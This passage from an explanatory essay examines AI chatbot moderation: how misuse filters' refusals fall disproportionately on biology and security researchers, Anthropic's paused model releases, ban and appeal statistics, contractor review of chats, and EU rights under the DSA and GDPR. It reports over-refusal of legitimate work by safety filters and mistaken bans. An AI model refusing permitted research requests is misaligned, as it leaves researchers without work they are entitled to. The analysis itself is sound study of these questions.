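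That is one request in 2,000, which most users would never notice. But the refusals aren't spread evenly. If one request in 100 concerns biology or chemistry that sounds dangerous, and all the refusals fall on these, researchers in those fields would see 5% of their requests refused. If such requests made up only one in 1,000, the filter would refuse half of them. A company should publish separate rates for biologists and security researchers, since the average mostly reflects people asking for recipes and help with emails.

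The filters also have to stop real attackers, and Anthropic is not satisfied with them. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. An alternative would be to lower the threshold on a weak filter, which would stop more attackers but also many more researchers. The pause makes everyone wait, including engineers who would use a new model to fix security flaws. If Anthropic gives selected customers early access in the meantime, only people on an approved-user list will be able to use its best models.

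### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic's transparency page lists the number of banned accounts, which OpenAI's October announcement did not include. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, and the company has updated the figures every six months.

| | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
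| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. The share of banned users who appealed stayed at roughly 3.5%, so a change in the appeal rate can't explain why reversals rose faster than bans. Either Anthropic made proportionally more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it became more willing to admit them.

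Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of the 11.4 million bans were wrong. The 42,000 reversals are a reasonable minimum. If the people who did not appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. That is probably much too high, because someone with a good case has more reason to appeal, and people who open accounts in bulk to send spam may open new ones instead of appealing.

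The figures do not prove that Anthropic's net has widened either. They count accounts rather than people, and they don't show how many bans were for violence, fraud or use from a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic has also broadened its description of the bans. In August 2025 it mentioned only breaches of its usage policy (Anthropic, 2025), while later reports also cover its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. This change cannot explain the jump in 2026, because Anthropic was already using the broader description for the second half of 2025. Growth in the number of users may explain some of the jump.

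In *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25* (2026), a post on OpenAI's user forum, a paying customer complains of losing several days of study and personal projects while an appeal went unanswered. The complaint shows why the speed of an appeal matters as well as its outcome, since winning an appeal after a month is little help to someone with a deadline next week. A single complaint cannot establish how often users lose time this way, or even that the ban was wrong.

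### The contractors who read chats

People also read ChatGPT conversations for reasons unrelated to dangerous users. Cox (2026) reported in the 404 Media article *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate ChatGPT's replies. The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI tries to remove personal information beforehand but acknowledged that some gets through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

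This practice is better described as an old use of the data that most people have never noticed than as function creep. OpenAI warned users when it launched ChatGPT in 2022 that trainers might review their conversations, and it has a setting that lets people keep their chats out of model improvement. The practice looks like function creep because people write to ChatGPT to get an answer, not to help train it. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

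This review is also not net-widening, because the contractors are judging ChatGPT rather than the user. Cox's reporting gives no evidence that they look for dangerous people, pass names to OpenAI's safety team or train models on chats that the safety software has flagged. Any of these would change the purpose of the review, and the change would be easy to make, because a contractor who comes across a plan for a murder has an obvious moral reason to tell someone. OpenAI could then gain hundreds of additional reviewers reading chats that no software had flagged.

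Cox's findings matter for privacy because the previous estimates of how many chats OpenAI's reviewers might read covered only the search for violence. The chance that a stranger will read a user's chat also depends on the contractors, who may well read far more.

### What European law gives the user

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to explain its decision when it suspends or closes an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms. The explanation must include the facts behind the decision, whether software made it and how the user can challenge it. Online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and cannot rely entirely on software to resolve them. Their users can also take the dispute to an independent body.

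It is unclear how much of the EU Digital Services Act applies to private chats. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that the Act covers some of their services, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes automated detection and user reports for the Anthropic services it covers. But a chatbot that answers one person in private is not clearly a platform, so its users may have a right to an explanation but not to the full complaints process. An adult whom ChatGPT misclassifies as a teenager probably has neither right, because OpenAI is not accusing that person of breaking a rule.

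The GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and bars them from using it in ways that are incompatible with those purposes. If OpenAI predicted ages to protect minors and later used the same predictions to target advertisements at adults, it would have to show that the new use was compatible or find another legal basis, such as consent. But a company can weaken this rule by listing many purposes at the start, and most users won't read the list.

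The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law allows them or the person has explicitly consented. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. OpenAI says trained staff assess flagged accounts, which should keep most of its bans outside the restriction as long as the staff really decide. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a check by someone who approves nearly every flag might not count as human review.

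It is harder to say whether ended chats, automatic pauses and age predictions count as serious effects. Losing access to violent role-play is unlikely to, but a pause might if someone needs the account for work. No court has settled the question for ChatGPT's controls. Europeans can ask OpenAI for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and OpenAI provides an email address for objections to age prediction. Someone who suspects that an old chat has made ChatGPT answer more cautiously could find out by requesting their data, provided OpenAI treats the warning sign as personal data and doesn't withhold it to stop people from evading the filter.
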